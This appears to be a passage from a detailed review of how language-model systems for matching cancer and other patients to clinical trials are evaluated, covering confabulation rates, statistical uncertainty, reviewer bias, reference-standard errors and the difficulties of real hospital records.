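There is only thin evidence for the claim in the preprint's abstract that biomarker matching is a particular strength of the system. The result for "met" was 91% on the biomarker criteria and 88.8% on the TREC patients, a difference of about two percentage points.

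### Newer systems

Much of the newer work scores the labels. At the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting, Jai Patel of Atrium Health presented a system that combines hospital records with decision rules based on language models. VJOncology's *Validation of an AI-enabled clinical trial matching solution in cancer patients* (2026) reports that the system and expert research coordinators agreed strongly on individual criteria. This agreement is useful evidence about misclassification but not about confabulation.

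*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) tests JEV and a Qwen model on 774 pairs from the TrialGPT data and 1,274 pairs from two collections of real hospital records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The paper distinguishes agreement with the reference labels from clinical correctness. In one case, a patient has several symptoms that overlap with a complex syndrome named in the criterion, but the note doesn't establish how long they have lasted or whether every required component is present. Two careful doctors could label this patient differently, so a model that disagreed with the reference label would not necessarily be wrong.

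The developers of VERDICT, which derives its decisions with a logic program, had clinicians review its rationales. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reports that the clinicians preferred them. This preference is hard to turn into an error rate, because the better of two rationales can still contain an invented fact.

*TrialJev* scores each patient-trial pair without explaining the criteria, so it can't confabulate. A coordinator who doubts a score, however, has no explanation to check.

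### How to review a system criterion by criterion

A hospital that wants figures for its own system and patients has to run its own review. The two published reviews show most of what the hospital needs to get right.

#### Choosing the pairs

The sample determines which errors a review can find. It should include every label that the system produces, because a review of only "met" labels can't find missed matches. It should also include criteria that the record does not cover. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared language models with oncologists, both working from tumour board reports, but its researchers first removed criteria that the reports had no data on, such as life expectancy and contraceptive use. This makes for a cleaner test of how well a model reads, but it removes many of the cases in which a model might invent an answer.

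Data sets differ widely in how often information is missing. In the test of JEV, the reference label was "insufficient information" for 44% of the MIMIC-III pairs and 3% of the MIMIC-IV pairs. Always guessing when information is missing would therefore lower a model's score far more on the MIMIC-III pairs.

If some labels are rare, reviewers can sample the same number of pairs for each label, then weight each label's error rate by how often the system assigns it. Suppose they find that 10 of 100 "met" labels and 2 of 100 "not met" labels are wrong. The simple average is 6%, but if the system answers "met" only a fifth of the time, its overall error rate for these two labels is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

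#### Hiding the model's answer

Reviewers should choose their own label from the record before they see the model's label or explanation. In the TrialGPT review, the physicians had GPT-4's output while they worked, which may have influenced some of them to agree with it. Labeling first takes longer, but it gives the hospital a reference standard that it can reuse when it changes models.

Reviewers can rate an explanation without knowing where it came from. *POET* (2026), a study of software that suggests eligibility criteria for new trials, had clinicians rate suggestions from two versions of the software without knowing which version produced each one. A hospital could similarly give reviewers an unlabeled mix of explanations from its current model, a possible replacement and a research coordinator. It should also choose reviewers who did not help build the system.

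#### Scoring label, explanation and evidence separately

One overall rating hides too much. Take the explanation "Met. She had eight cycles of trastuzumab, and her ejection fraction stayed at 60%", with a reference to the note about trastuzumab. For Mrs. Lind, whose heart function nobody has measured, the scores would be:

| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Label | Correct |
| Explanation, claim 1: eight cycles of trastuzumab | Supported by the record |
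| Explanation, claim 2: ejection fraction of 60% | Absent from the record |
| Evidence | The cited note supports claim 1 only |

On TrialGPT's scale, this explanation might count as "partially correct", the same rating as one that only left out the number of cycles. Reviewers can distinguish the two by checking each claim against the whole record and marking it as supported, contradicted or absent, with separate marks for reasonable inferences and omissions. When the record contains nothing relevant, the model should cite nothing, and reviewers should score that too.

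Researchers in neighbouring fields also disagree on whether to grade confabulations by severity. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which concerns software that writes case reports on rare diseases, counts any hallucinated content as a failure. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, a study of chatbot answers about sedation, uses a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (major clinically misleading or incorrect information). A pass-or-fail rule is easier to apply consistently, but for trial matching a severity grade is probably worth the extra effort, since an invented heart measurement can endanger a patient in a way that a wrong date for a routine visit usually can't.

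The results should report the label and explanation scores together, especially how many correct labels had unsupported explanations, because readers can't work out that number from separate totals.

#### Settling disagreements

At least two reviewers should judge each pair independently, and the report should state how often they agreed before any discussion. Simple agreement can be misleading for confabulations. If two reviewers each find nine confabulations among 950 explanations, with none in common, they still agree on 932 explanations (98.1%) because both passed nearly everything. Cohen's kappa is about −0.01, which means they agree no better than if each had chosen nine at random.

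In an evaluation of MedCaseAgent, a language model and clinicians both judged all 30 outputs free of hallucination. They agreed perfectly, but kappa is undefined when every rating is the same. These ratings also don't show whether the model or the clinicians would recognise a hallucination. A hospital could test this by adding some explanations with known false statements to the sample.

Reviewers then have to resolve the pairs on which they differ, because leaving those pairs out would make the task look easier than it is. The POET researchers kept only the 145 of 200 ratings on which their two clinicians agreed, and a language model's ratings matched 77% of those. The 55 ratings they left out were probably harder.

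A majority vote is a sensible way to settle questions of clinical judgement, such as whether a patient's heart disease is "significant", but not whether a fact is in the record. In the TrialGPT review, if one physician noticed an invented test result and the other two missed it, the consensus rating would still have been "correct". If any reviewer reports a confabulation, all of them should check the record again.

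Language models can take over some of this work. Five GPT-5 judges labeled one of VERDICT's test sets, and a clinician checked a subset. This makes large reviews affordable, but models of the same family may make the same mistakes, so the clinician should check some pairs on which all the judges agreed.

Some pairs will remain undecided because the criterion is unclear. Reviewers should report these pairs separately and ask the trial's investigators what they meant by the criterion.

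## What do the published error rates mean for one criterion and for one patient?

In expert reviews, TrialGPT (GPT-4, 2024) had a label accuracy of 87.3% over 1,015 patient-criterion pairs, and TrialMatchAI (a fine-tuned Phi-4, 2025) had a confabulation rate of 0.95%, or nine in 950. Both figures are estimates from limited samples, and both describe single criteria, whereas a coordinator has to decide whether a patient is eligible for a whole trial.

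### How precise is nine in 950?

Another 950 pairs from the same source would probably have produced a different number of confabulations, perhaps six or thirteen. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For nine confabulations in 950 pairs, Wilson's method, which suits rare events, gives an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The true rate could therefore be about half the published rate or nearly double it.

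Even if reviewers find no confabulation in n explanations, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, or 10% for 30 explanations.

For more common outcomes, a simpler formula works. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a proportion p from n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval as p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For TrialGPT's 87.3%, the interval is 85.3% to 89.3%.

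Both intervals wrongly assume that the pairs are independent. TrialGPT's 1,015 pairs came from only 53 patients, about 19 each. If one patient's note is vague about dates, the model may mislabel several of her pairs for the same reason, so 19 pairs from her are less informative than 19 from different patients. When Miller corrected for this kind of grouping on standard language-model tests, the standard errors were 1.1 to 3 times as large as the uncorrected ones.

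A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per patient and ρ is the correlation between errors for the same patient. TrialMatchAI's pairs came from at most 125 patients, so m averages at least 7.6. If ρ were 0.1, which is only a guess, the interval for confabulations would widen to about 0.4% to 2.1%, and TrialGPT's interval for label accuracy would widen to about 84% to 91%.

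#### Comparing two systems

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a system with a 0.5% confabulation rate is really better than one with 1%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of pairs needed for each system is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, n is roughly 4,700, almost five times the size of the TrialMatchAI review. At two minutes per explanation, experts would need over 150 hours to review each system. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for comparing language models, includes this type of calculation.

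Two reviews of 950 pairs each could reliably distinguish a 1% error rate only from a rate of about 2.7% or more. Some criteria are hard for every model, so a hospital can reduce the work by giving both systems the same pairs and comparing their results pair by pair. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.5, about 2,500 pairs would be enough. Grouping by patient raises this number again.

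### From one criterion to a whole trial

If errors were independent, the chance that a system labels every criterion correctly would be its accuracy on one criterion raised to the power of the number of criteria. The table shows this chance for the two published rates, which come from different systems.

| Criteria in the trial | At least one confabulation (0.95% per criterion) | Every label right (87.3% per criterion) |
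|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 51% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 17% | 7% |
| 40 | 32% | 0.4% |

For a trial with 20 criteria, a coordinator would find at least one confabulation in about one patient-trial pair in six. The uncertainty also grows, because a true rate between 0.5% and 1.8% per criterion would mean confabulations in 10% to 30% of pairs. For all 20 labels to be right in half of the pairs, the accuracy per criterion would have to be 96.6%.

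The real figures will differ from the table, partly because errors cluster in certain patients. Clustering leaves more patients with no errors and gives the others more errors each. Suppose a model labels 97% of criteria correctly for the half of patients with clear notes and 77.6% for the half with confusing notes. Its average is still 87.3%, but it would get all 20 labels right for over a quarter of patients instead of 7%, and nearly all of those patients would have clear notes.

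Errors also cluster by criterion. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, the models disagreed with human reviewers more often on longer criteria. If a model consistently misreads one long criterion, it will make the same mistake for many of the patients it screens for that trial.

#### Errors that do not change the verdict

Many wrong labels don't change the eligibility decision. If Mrs. Lind's scan had shown brain metastases, she would be ineligible whatever the system wrote about her ejection fraction.

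*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* reports that VERDICT, the system that derives decisions with a logic program, translated 94.3% of criteria into logic entirely correctly. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, 69% of trials with 20 criteria would contain at least one mistranslated criterion. Yet misreadings of the text, including mistranslated criteria, led to wrong decisions in only 10 of the 363 TREC 2021 pairs (2.8%).

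Other studies report accuracy for both single criteria and whole trials. Morrison and colleagues list a 2024 study by Lai and colleagues in which GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 96.7% of criteria and reached 90.7% accuracy on patient-trial matches. If each match had depended on getting 20 independent criteria right, 96.7% per criterion would have meant 51% per match. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Yuan and colleagues that, for stroke patients, had an F1 score of 0.91 on criteria and 0.81 on whole trials. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. In both studies, whole-trial results are worse than criterion results, but far better than multiplying the per-criterion results would predict.

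### False matches and false rejections

When a system applies the strict rule, under which one disqualifying label is enough to reject a patient, errors on different criteria mostly add up to false rejections. Take an invented system that wrongly disqualifies patients on 2% of the criteria they pass and overlooks 10% of the criteria they fail. For a trial with 20 criteria and independent errors:

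| Patient | Wrong verdict | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | False rejection | 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% |
| Fails one criterion | False match | 0.10 × 0.98¹⁹ = 6.8% |
| Fails two criteria | False match | 0.10² × 0.98¹⁸ = 0.7% |

This system is five times as likely to miss a failed criterion as to mark a met one as failed, but it still rejects a third of eligible patients because one false failure among the 20 labels is enough to exclude someone. It usually accepts an ineligible patient only if it misses the particular criterion she fails.

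#### What each error costs

Most false matches cost little if a coordinator catches them when checking the record, but they become expensive once the patient reaches formal screening. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, which describes a system for early cancer trials, cites figures of $25,000 and up to 8.5 hours of staff time for each patient who fails formal screening. It also cites a failure rate of 24.6% in phase I trials, and 78.2% at a centre that also counted inaccurate prescreening decisions.

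A false rejection does the hospital no visible harm, but the patient loses an option she may never hear about, and the trial loses a participant. In the pancreatic cancer study, sensitivity for eligibility was 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 83.9% for GPT-4.5 and 92.2% for the much smaller Mistral-7B, so the models missed between 8% and 17% of eligible cases. A model that accepts nearly everyone also misses very few eligible cases, so sensitivity alone doesn't show that Mistral-7B is the best of the three.

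People also miss eligible patients. In *Translating evidence into practice*, a version of TrialGPT adapted to run inside one institution had higher sensitivity than manual screening and comparable specificity. A fair evaluation therefore compares a system's false rejection rate with that of the hospital's current process, which the hospital may never have measured.

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are eligible, with a system that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

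| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a match | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| System rejects | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Staff will find the 95 false matches during their normal work. To find the five false rejections, someone has to reread rejected records, and would need a random sample of about 390 of the 860 for a 95% chance of finding even one. A hospital that audits only 50 rejected patients and finds no mistakes learns very little, because a sample that small would probably miss all five.

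Because false rejections are so hard to find later, it usually makes sense to set a prescreening system to accept doubtful cases, but the extra checking can outweigh the benefit. If a more lenient setting raised sensitivity to 96% but lowered specificity to 80%, the hospital would find three more eligible patients and 95 more false matches. Staff would check about 33 extra records for each extra patient, compared with 20 per eligible patient if they read all 1,000 records by hand. That may be worthwhile for a rare-disease trial about to close for lack of participants, but probably not for a trial that fills easily.

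### How reliable are the experts' labels?

All these calculations treat the reference standard as correct. If the experts are wrong on 5% of criteria, a perfect model would score 95%. A model that is wrong on 2% of criteria, independently of the experts, would appear to be wrong on almost 7%. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the reference standard.

In *End-To-End Clinical Trial Matching with Large Language Models*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on 51 synthetic patient records and compared its labels with those of human experts. The model's accuracy was 88.0% per criterion. They then used the model's feedback to re-examine the criteria it had been marked wrong on, and concluded that 39.3% of these were ambiguous or inaccurately annotated. After they refined the reference standard, accuracy rose to 92.7%.

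The model was first counted wrong on 12.0% of criteria, and 39.3% of 12.0% is 4.7%, which matches the size of the improvement. The model therefore appears to have received full credit for every revised criterion, including the ambiguous ones.

#### Experts make mistakes

One reading of this result is that experts get tired, overlook things and interpret vague criteria differently. Related tasks provide good evidence for this. *RadOnc-GPT* (2025) describes a system that labels outcomes for cancer patients, such as whether a tumour has returned. Experts reviewed all 48 cases in which the system disagreed with the existing labels and found that the existing label was wrong in 30 of them. Correcting for this raised the system's accuracy from 87.8% to 95.4%. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, an emergency physician reviewed the automatic scoring. Errors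 in the reference answers caused 63% of the cases in which the scoring had wrongly failed an answer.

Experts also disagree with each other. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two oncologists independently answered each question about a patient without seeing any system's output. They agreed directly on 65.2% of the answers, and Cohen's kappa fell from 0.69 for the simplest questions to 0.57 for the most complex. A senior haematologist then classified the disagreements. Only 8.4% of the adjudicated cases were clinically significant, and most of the rest were equivalent answers or differences of no clinical importance. Some of the disagreements counted as errors in trial matching are probably just as harmless.

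#### Experts can be swayed

The reviewers may instead have changed their minds because they saw the model's argument. A fluent explanation can make a doubtful label look reasonable, especially if the criterion is vague. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of model suggestions on 410 crowdworkers who were labelling conversations by theme. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 tended to adopt them, and scoring the models against the resulting labels significantly raised their measured performance. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that experts can be influenced too. Expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they had its suggestions.

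Both of those studies used subjective tasks with several defensible answers. Whether a record contains an ejection fraction is much less open to interpretation. In *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), two clinical reviewers labeled 24 cases from patient charts before seeing the model's answers. After seeing them, both reviewers rejected the same five wrong labels. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and selected, and reviewers who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway.

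Both readings are probably true of Ferber and colleagues' result. A second look can settle whether a criterion was wrongly annotated, and evidence from other fields makes a substantial number of such errors plausible. Persuasion can have the most influence when a criterion is ambiguous. The abstract gives one figure for both kinds of criteria, so the 92.7% is best read as an upper estimate.

Second, the re-examination covered only disagreements. If the model and the experts had made the same mistake, nobody would have looked again, so this procedure can only raise the score. If 2% of the labels they agreed on were wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall from 92.7% to about 90.9%. The review in *RadOnc-GPT* has the same limitation. A fairer procedure would mix disagreements with a random sample of agreements and present both possible labels, each with an argument, without revealing which came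 from the model.

### Why rates from different studies cannot be ranked

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of trial matching and concluded that differences in data and measures limited comparison between them. In their table, GPT-4's accuracy per criterion in four 2024 studies was 68% (Gupta and colleagues), 84% (Beattie and colleagues), 87% (the same group, on the n2c2 records) and 87.3% (the TrialGPT review). The versions of GPT-4 and the prompts may have differed, but much of the 19-point spread must come from the patients, criteria and scoring.

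*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* removes some of these differences by running the same two models on three data sets. JEV chooses among fixed labels without writing any text, and Qwen Flash is an ordinary language model. Their accuracy when they judged all of a patient's criteria together was:

| Data set | JEV | Qwen Flash |
|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT pairs | 73% | 75% |
| MIMIC-III questions | 76% | 56% |
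| MIMIC-IV questions | 91% | 92% |

Qwen Flash scored 56% on MIMIC-III and 92% on MIMIC-IV, so a paper that tested it on only one of these data sets could have reported either figure. About nine-tenths of its errors on MIMIC-III were definite answers to cases where the reference label was "insufficient information". It gave a definite answer in 128 of those 142 cases. Errors of this kind lower its MIMIC-IV score very little, because the record there rarely lacks the answer.

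The first row also shows how a reference standard can favour one model. Qwen Flash, released in 2026, scored 75% on 774 of the pairs from the TrialGPT review, while GPT-4 had scored 87.3% on the full set two years earlier. The physicians who made the reference labels could see GPT-4's answers, so where a criterion was ambiguous, the "correct" label may be GPT-4's. Qwen Flash is also a small, inexpensive model and may well be worse at this task.

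Confabulation rates are even harder to compare, because the definitions differ as well. A system with a rate of 2% on ten years of hospital records, counting unsupported inferences, could be more reliable than TrialMatchAI, which had a rate of 0.95% on short synthetic notes. To find out, a hospital would have to run both systems on the same patients and criteria, with the same labels and reviewers.

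## What goes wrong with real hospital records?

The patient notes in the TrialGPT review averaged 89 words. Patients screened for a heart failure trial by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, had an average of 120 notes each from the previous two years, and the longest note was about 13 pages. Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested their record-search system, RECTIFIER, on these patients in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*.

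Many people write a hospital record over several years, without a particular trial in mind, whereas a case description is a summary that one person wrote in one sitting. Later notes in a record can contradict earlier ones, and facts needed to judge eligibility may be missing. The format also causes problems. In *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025) worked with records that research sites had uploaded as PDF files, 28 pages long on average. In a sample of 1,000 pages, 46% contained tables, graphs, images or handwriting, which a program that reads only plain text can easily garble or miss.

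Much of the research avoids these problems. Of the 31 studies Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 16 used public data sets of synthetic or de-identified patients, and only two used data from ongoing randomised trials.

### Searching the record

RECTIFIER uses GPT-4 to answer 13 yes-or-no questions about each patient. For each question, a search picks the three most relevant pieces of the notes. With small pieces, the search missed that one patient had stopped taking ambrisentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. GPT-4 relied on accurate but outdated text and incorrectly classified the patient as still taking the drug. Pieces of 1,000 tokens gave better results than pieces of 500 on 10 of the 13 questions.

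The n2c2 records are short enough for the model to read in full, without a search. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, compared the two approaches with MedGemma-27B, a medical model that they trained further for the task. By their count, the records averaged 5,290 tokens, and the search reduced this to 1,403. The model's F1 score was 0.891 with the search and 0.885 without it.

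That difference is too small to mean much with 86 test patients. The comparison also slightly favours the search, because the full-text version cut records off at 8,192 tokens and the longest record had 15,186 tokens.

Callies and colleagues got a different result on the same data with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Every search setting they tried found fewer met criteria than reading all the notes did, although precision hardly changed. They attribute the missed criteria to o1 never marking a criterion as met without evidence, so when the search misses a relevant passage, o1 wrongly marks the criterion "not met".

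Crude filtering hurts performance more than search does. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping only the sentences that named a medical problem, and the F1 score of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.867 to 0.829. Such a filter often discards the sentences that record whether a patient speaks English or drinks too much. On these criteria, the search beat the shortest version of the filter by more than 40 points.

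RECTIFIER used retrieval partly to save money. Asking the 13 questions one by one cost about 10 cents per patient. Combining all the exclusion questions into one request cut this to 2 cents, but sensitivity for overall eligibility fell from 92.3% to 73.7% and specificity from 93.9% to 77.9%, probably in part because one search then had to find evidence for 12 different criteria. Newer systems still use retrieval, including MSK-MATCH, which Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues built at Memorial Sloan Kettering (*AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, 2025).

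### Wrong reasoning or missing passages?

A hospital needs to know whether its wrong labels come from the search or from the model, because a better model won't fix a poor search.

Beattie and colleagues studied this in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching* (2024), using models that are now old. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an accuracy of 0.81 on 2,366 patient-criterion pairs from 182 n2c2 patients. GPT-4 reached 0.87, but was tested on only 40 patients because of its cost. For each criterion, a search gave the model five passages from the patient's records, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The researchers read the model's rationales for its wrong labels and compared them with the records.

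They describe the causes in words and give no count for each. However, the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that they report for each criterion are enough to work out how many of GPT-4's labels were wrong, and in which direction:

| Criterion | Wrong labels (of 40) | Wrongly "met" | Wrongly "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack in the past 6 months | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Dietary supplement in the past 2 months | 12 | 2 | 10 |
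| Advanced cardiovascular disease | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Major complication of diabetes | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| High creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| The other eight criteria together | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| **Total** | **68** | **30** | **38** |

The search failures that Beattie and colleagues describe all led to a wrong "not met", because GPT-4 received no evidence. Failures of this kind can explain at most 38 of the 68 errors, or 56%. The true share is probably lower, since GPT-4 may also have misread passages that the search did find. A search can also cause a wrong "met", as in the ambrisentan case, but the researchers attribute most wrong "met" labels to reasoning.

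On the heart attack criterion, GPT-4 reasoned wrongly about dates. It counted real heart attacks that had happened more than six months earlier, which was too long ago to qualify. For advanced cardiovascular disease, patients had to have at least two items from a list, such as a past heart attack or current angina. GPT-4 picked out relevant facts but answered "met" for all 40 patients, so its 78% accuracy on this criterion is just the share of patients who met it.

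The researchers also blame dates for the errors on dietary supplements, saying that GPT-4 counted supplements that patients had taken too long ago to qualify. That explains the two wrong "met" labels, but in the other ten errors the patient had taken a supplement recently and GPT-4 answered "not met". In those cases GPT-4 probably missed the passage, because a supplement may appear only once, in a long list of medicines.

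GPT-3.5 Turbo also confabulated, citing evidence that was not in the record or that came from the researchers' instructions. If the instructions for Mrs. Lind's trial gave 60% as an example of a normal ejection fraction, the model might report 60% as her result. The researchers saw this far less often with GPT-4, but they give no rate for either model.

Much of GPT-4's accuracy depended on those instructions. It scored 0.87 with guidance that people had written and refined for each criterion, but 0.77 with guidance it had written itself. The n2c2 set has only 13 fixed criteria, so people can write careful guidance for each one, but a hospital with hundreds of open trials would need guidance for thousands of criteria.

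### Why accuracy fell from 93% to 87%

Callies and colleagues work with Inato, a company that helps research sites find patients. Their system treats each page of a record as an image, searches for the pages relevant to a criterion, and asks o1 for a label. Its accuracy was 93% on 2,366 n2c2 pairs. They then let 30 US research sites use it and collected 7,021 labelled pairs, covering 485 patients, 36 trials and 650 criteria. Its accuracy on these pairs was 87%.

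The researchers attribute the drop mainly to how coordinators treat incomplete records. Over 80% of the wrong labels counted against the patient, either by marking an inclusion criterion as unmet or an exclusion criterion as met. When the system reported that a patient met an exclusion criterion, the reference label matched only 59% of the time. They think coordinators were reluctant to rule anyone out without checking further.

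This is plausible, and such caution makes sense at prescreening. But the figures can't show whether the coordinators were too lenient or the system decided on too little evidence. For example, if a record lists "possible hepatitis" and the trial excludes patients with hepatitis, o1 might mark the exclusion criterion as "met" where a coordinator would order a blood test.

The two tests also differed in other ways. On n2c2, the system read every note, while at the sites it read only the top three results for each search instruction. The n2c2 data had two labels, while the site data had three, including one for insufficient information. The 650 site criteria came straight from real protocols, and no one had removed the hard ones.

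The biggest change was in the reference standard. Two experts had labelled each n2c2 patient without seeing the system's output. At each site, one person saw the system's label, rationale and source quotations, then confirmed or corrected the label. Some users gave only an overall judgement of the patient, from which the researchers inferred labels for individual criteria.

Labels that favoured the patient, such as a met inclusion criterion, had a precision of 1.00 at the sites, compared with 0.92 for "met" on n2c2. Messy records should make the task harder, so the perfect score probably means that users seldom questioned a label that kept a patient eligible, which would make the system look better than it was. The 87% is best read as the rate at which users accepted the labels, which could be higher or lower than the true accuracy.

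Most of the labels also came from a few sites and specialties. Five of the 30 sites supplied 86% of them, and gastroenterology, lung and skin trials supplied 77%. Only seven of the 7,021 labels came from cancer trials, so the study provides almost no evidence about patients like Mrs. Lind.

### Contradictions and gaps

Unlu and colleagues describe a misleading note. An older woman with obesity had breathlessness on exertion, swollen legs and raised pressures in her heart, which all suggested heart failure. Her doctor had written that she did not have it, solely because a blood test was normal, but that test is less reliable in people with obesity. The study staff followed the doctor's note and answered "no". RECTIFIER's answer was "yes", and the expert clinician who set the reference standard agreed.

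Always relying on the most explicit sentence would have produced the wrong answer in this case, but a system that contradicts doctors' conclusions will sometimes be wrong to do so. Because RECTIFIER answers only "yes" or "no", nobody can tell whether GPT-4 weighed the symptoms or overlooked the note.

Missing information is more common than contradiction. When Li and colleagues looked up the exclusion criteria of five trials in the Mayo Clinic's data, they found usable information on diagnoses for 67% to 100% of patients, depending on the trial. They found no information on past surgery for any of the trials, and information on allergies for only one, where it covered 54% of patients. Free-text notes may contain more of this information.

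Sometimes the whole document is missing. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* excluded 46 of its 141 patients because the tumour board reports lacked the necessary data. Published accuracy figures usually cover only the patients who remain after such exclusions, and their records are better than average.

A system is likely to produce more false matches when the patient's description is shorter. In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Hung, Kuperman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 178 consecutive new patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering's head and neck cancer conference. The system searched the centre's 56 head and neck trials, and the model received only each patient's diagnosis, cancer stage, biomarkers and treatment setting. It suggested a trial every time the oncologists had recommended one (100% recall), but only 63% of its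 positive answers matched their recommendations.

The false matches are unsurprising, because the oncologists could consider the patients' kidney function, other illnesses and detailed treatment history, while the model had no information about them. Precision also varied by type of cancer, from 73% for head and neck cancers in the narrow sense to 33% for thyroid cancers. Hung and colleagues attribute this to how specific the prompt and the trial data were. A precision of 63% may be acceptable to a doctor who wants a short list to check by hand, as the model suggested only one trial per patient on average.

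### Where the cut-off lies

Many systems score each patient-trial pair and report a match if the score is high enough. When records are incomplete, eligible patients can fall just below the cut-off.

TRIAGE, the system that Jai Patel of Atrium Health presented to oncologists in 2026, shows how much this can matter. Patel and colleagues tested it on 820 patient-trial pairs from 198 people with breast, lung or pancreatic cancer, using their full records and complete trial protocols. Research coordinators reviewed a sample of 100 pairs. The results at two cut-offs were:

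| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, chosen in advance | 78.3% | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| 0.13 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 91.2% |

These figures imply that about a fifth of the pairs were eligible. If they hold for all 820 pairs, the higher cut-off misses about 35 eligible pairs, while the lower one misses about two but produces roughly six more false matches. Almost any hospital would accept that trade. However, the lower cut-off may do worse on new patients because it is the value that maximised sensitivity in this data. The reference standard is also unclear for the 720 pairs that the coordinators did not review.

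TRIAGE agreed with the coordinators in 93.1% of 1,770 judgements on single criteria, and in 94.2% after a second review. That review overturned the coordinator's decision in 10 of 25 disputed cases. As with Ferber and colleagues' re-examination, reviewing only the disagreements mostly raises the score.

A version of TrialGPT adapted for a San Antonio hospital had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Translating evidence into practice* (2026) describes a test on 149 patients for one trial, using Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on the hospital's own computers. The system found nine of the 11 eligible patients, a sensitivity of 81.8%, and wrongly matched three of the other 138, a specificity of 97.8%. Both missed patients scored about 1.7, just below the cut-off of 2. Because only 11 patients were eligible, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 52% to 95%.

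Some of this system's errors may come from missing information. It received only the progress notes, while the doctor who settled disagreements about eligibility had treated all 149 patients and knew them well. A coordinator who screened a subset by hand found four of the 11 eligible patients, so the notes were hard for people too.

### Which criteria fail most

Beattie and colleagues' lowest accuracy, 0.65, was on whether the patient had a heart attack in the past six months, a criterion that depends on dates. Better retrieval may not solve this, since Chen and colleagues found that search brought little improvement on the same criterion. The model has to establish when the event happened and compare that with the right reference date. The adapted TrialGPT scores each visit separately and then combines the scores, so it can't relate events from different visits.

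Time limits are also common. In Callies and colleagues' classification of criteria, about 42% of the site assessments involved one. The researchers in the pancreatic cancer study saw no timing errors, but each patient had a single report from one meeting, which made the reference date obvious.

**Past illness and earlier treatment.** The pancreatic cancer study found that models were poor at recognising relevant past events and recent conditions that had since resolved. A sentence about pneumonia in March stays in the record after the patient recovers, and the recovery may never be recorded. Treatments present the same problem because doctors record the start of a drug more reliably than its end. Unlu and colleagues suggest ranking search results by date when a criterion concerns the patient's current condition.

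**Measurements.** A model can find the right number and still compare it wrongly. In an example from Callies and colleagues, the required range for a lung function result was 40% to 80%. GPT-4o correctly quoted the patient's result as 82%, but stated that it was within the range and answered "met". A model can also miss a value. In Beattie and colleagues' test, GPT-4 overlooked five of the 12 patients who met the blood sugar criterion, although it never wrongly reported that a patient met it.

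**Clinical judgement.** RECTIFIER's accuracy on its 13 questions ranged from 97.9% to 100%. It was lowest for symptomatic heart failure, which requires weighing symptoms, scans and blood tests together. The study staff also did worst on this question, at 91.7%. Two of the adapted TrialGPT's three false matches were patients with Lewy body disease, a form of dementia that the system misclassified as psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. The third was a patient whose heart disease had recently worsened, which the protocol excluded for safety reasons.

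When a condition is rare, a system can have high accuracy without finding anyone who has it. Only 25 of the 1,482 patients in the RECTIFIER test had severe aortic valve disease, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 98.3% accurate on that question. RECTIFIER was 99.4% accurate. Its lowest sensitivity across the 13 questions was 75%, meaning that for at least one criterion it missed a quarter of the patients who met it. RECTIFIER also did well partly because the researchers had refined each question on 382 other patients and removed patients for whom none of the 13 questions had an answer. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility* advises that a clinician still make the final check.

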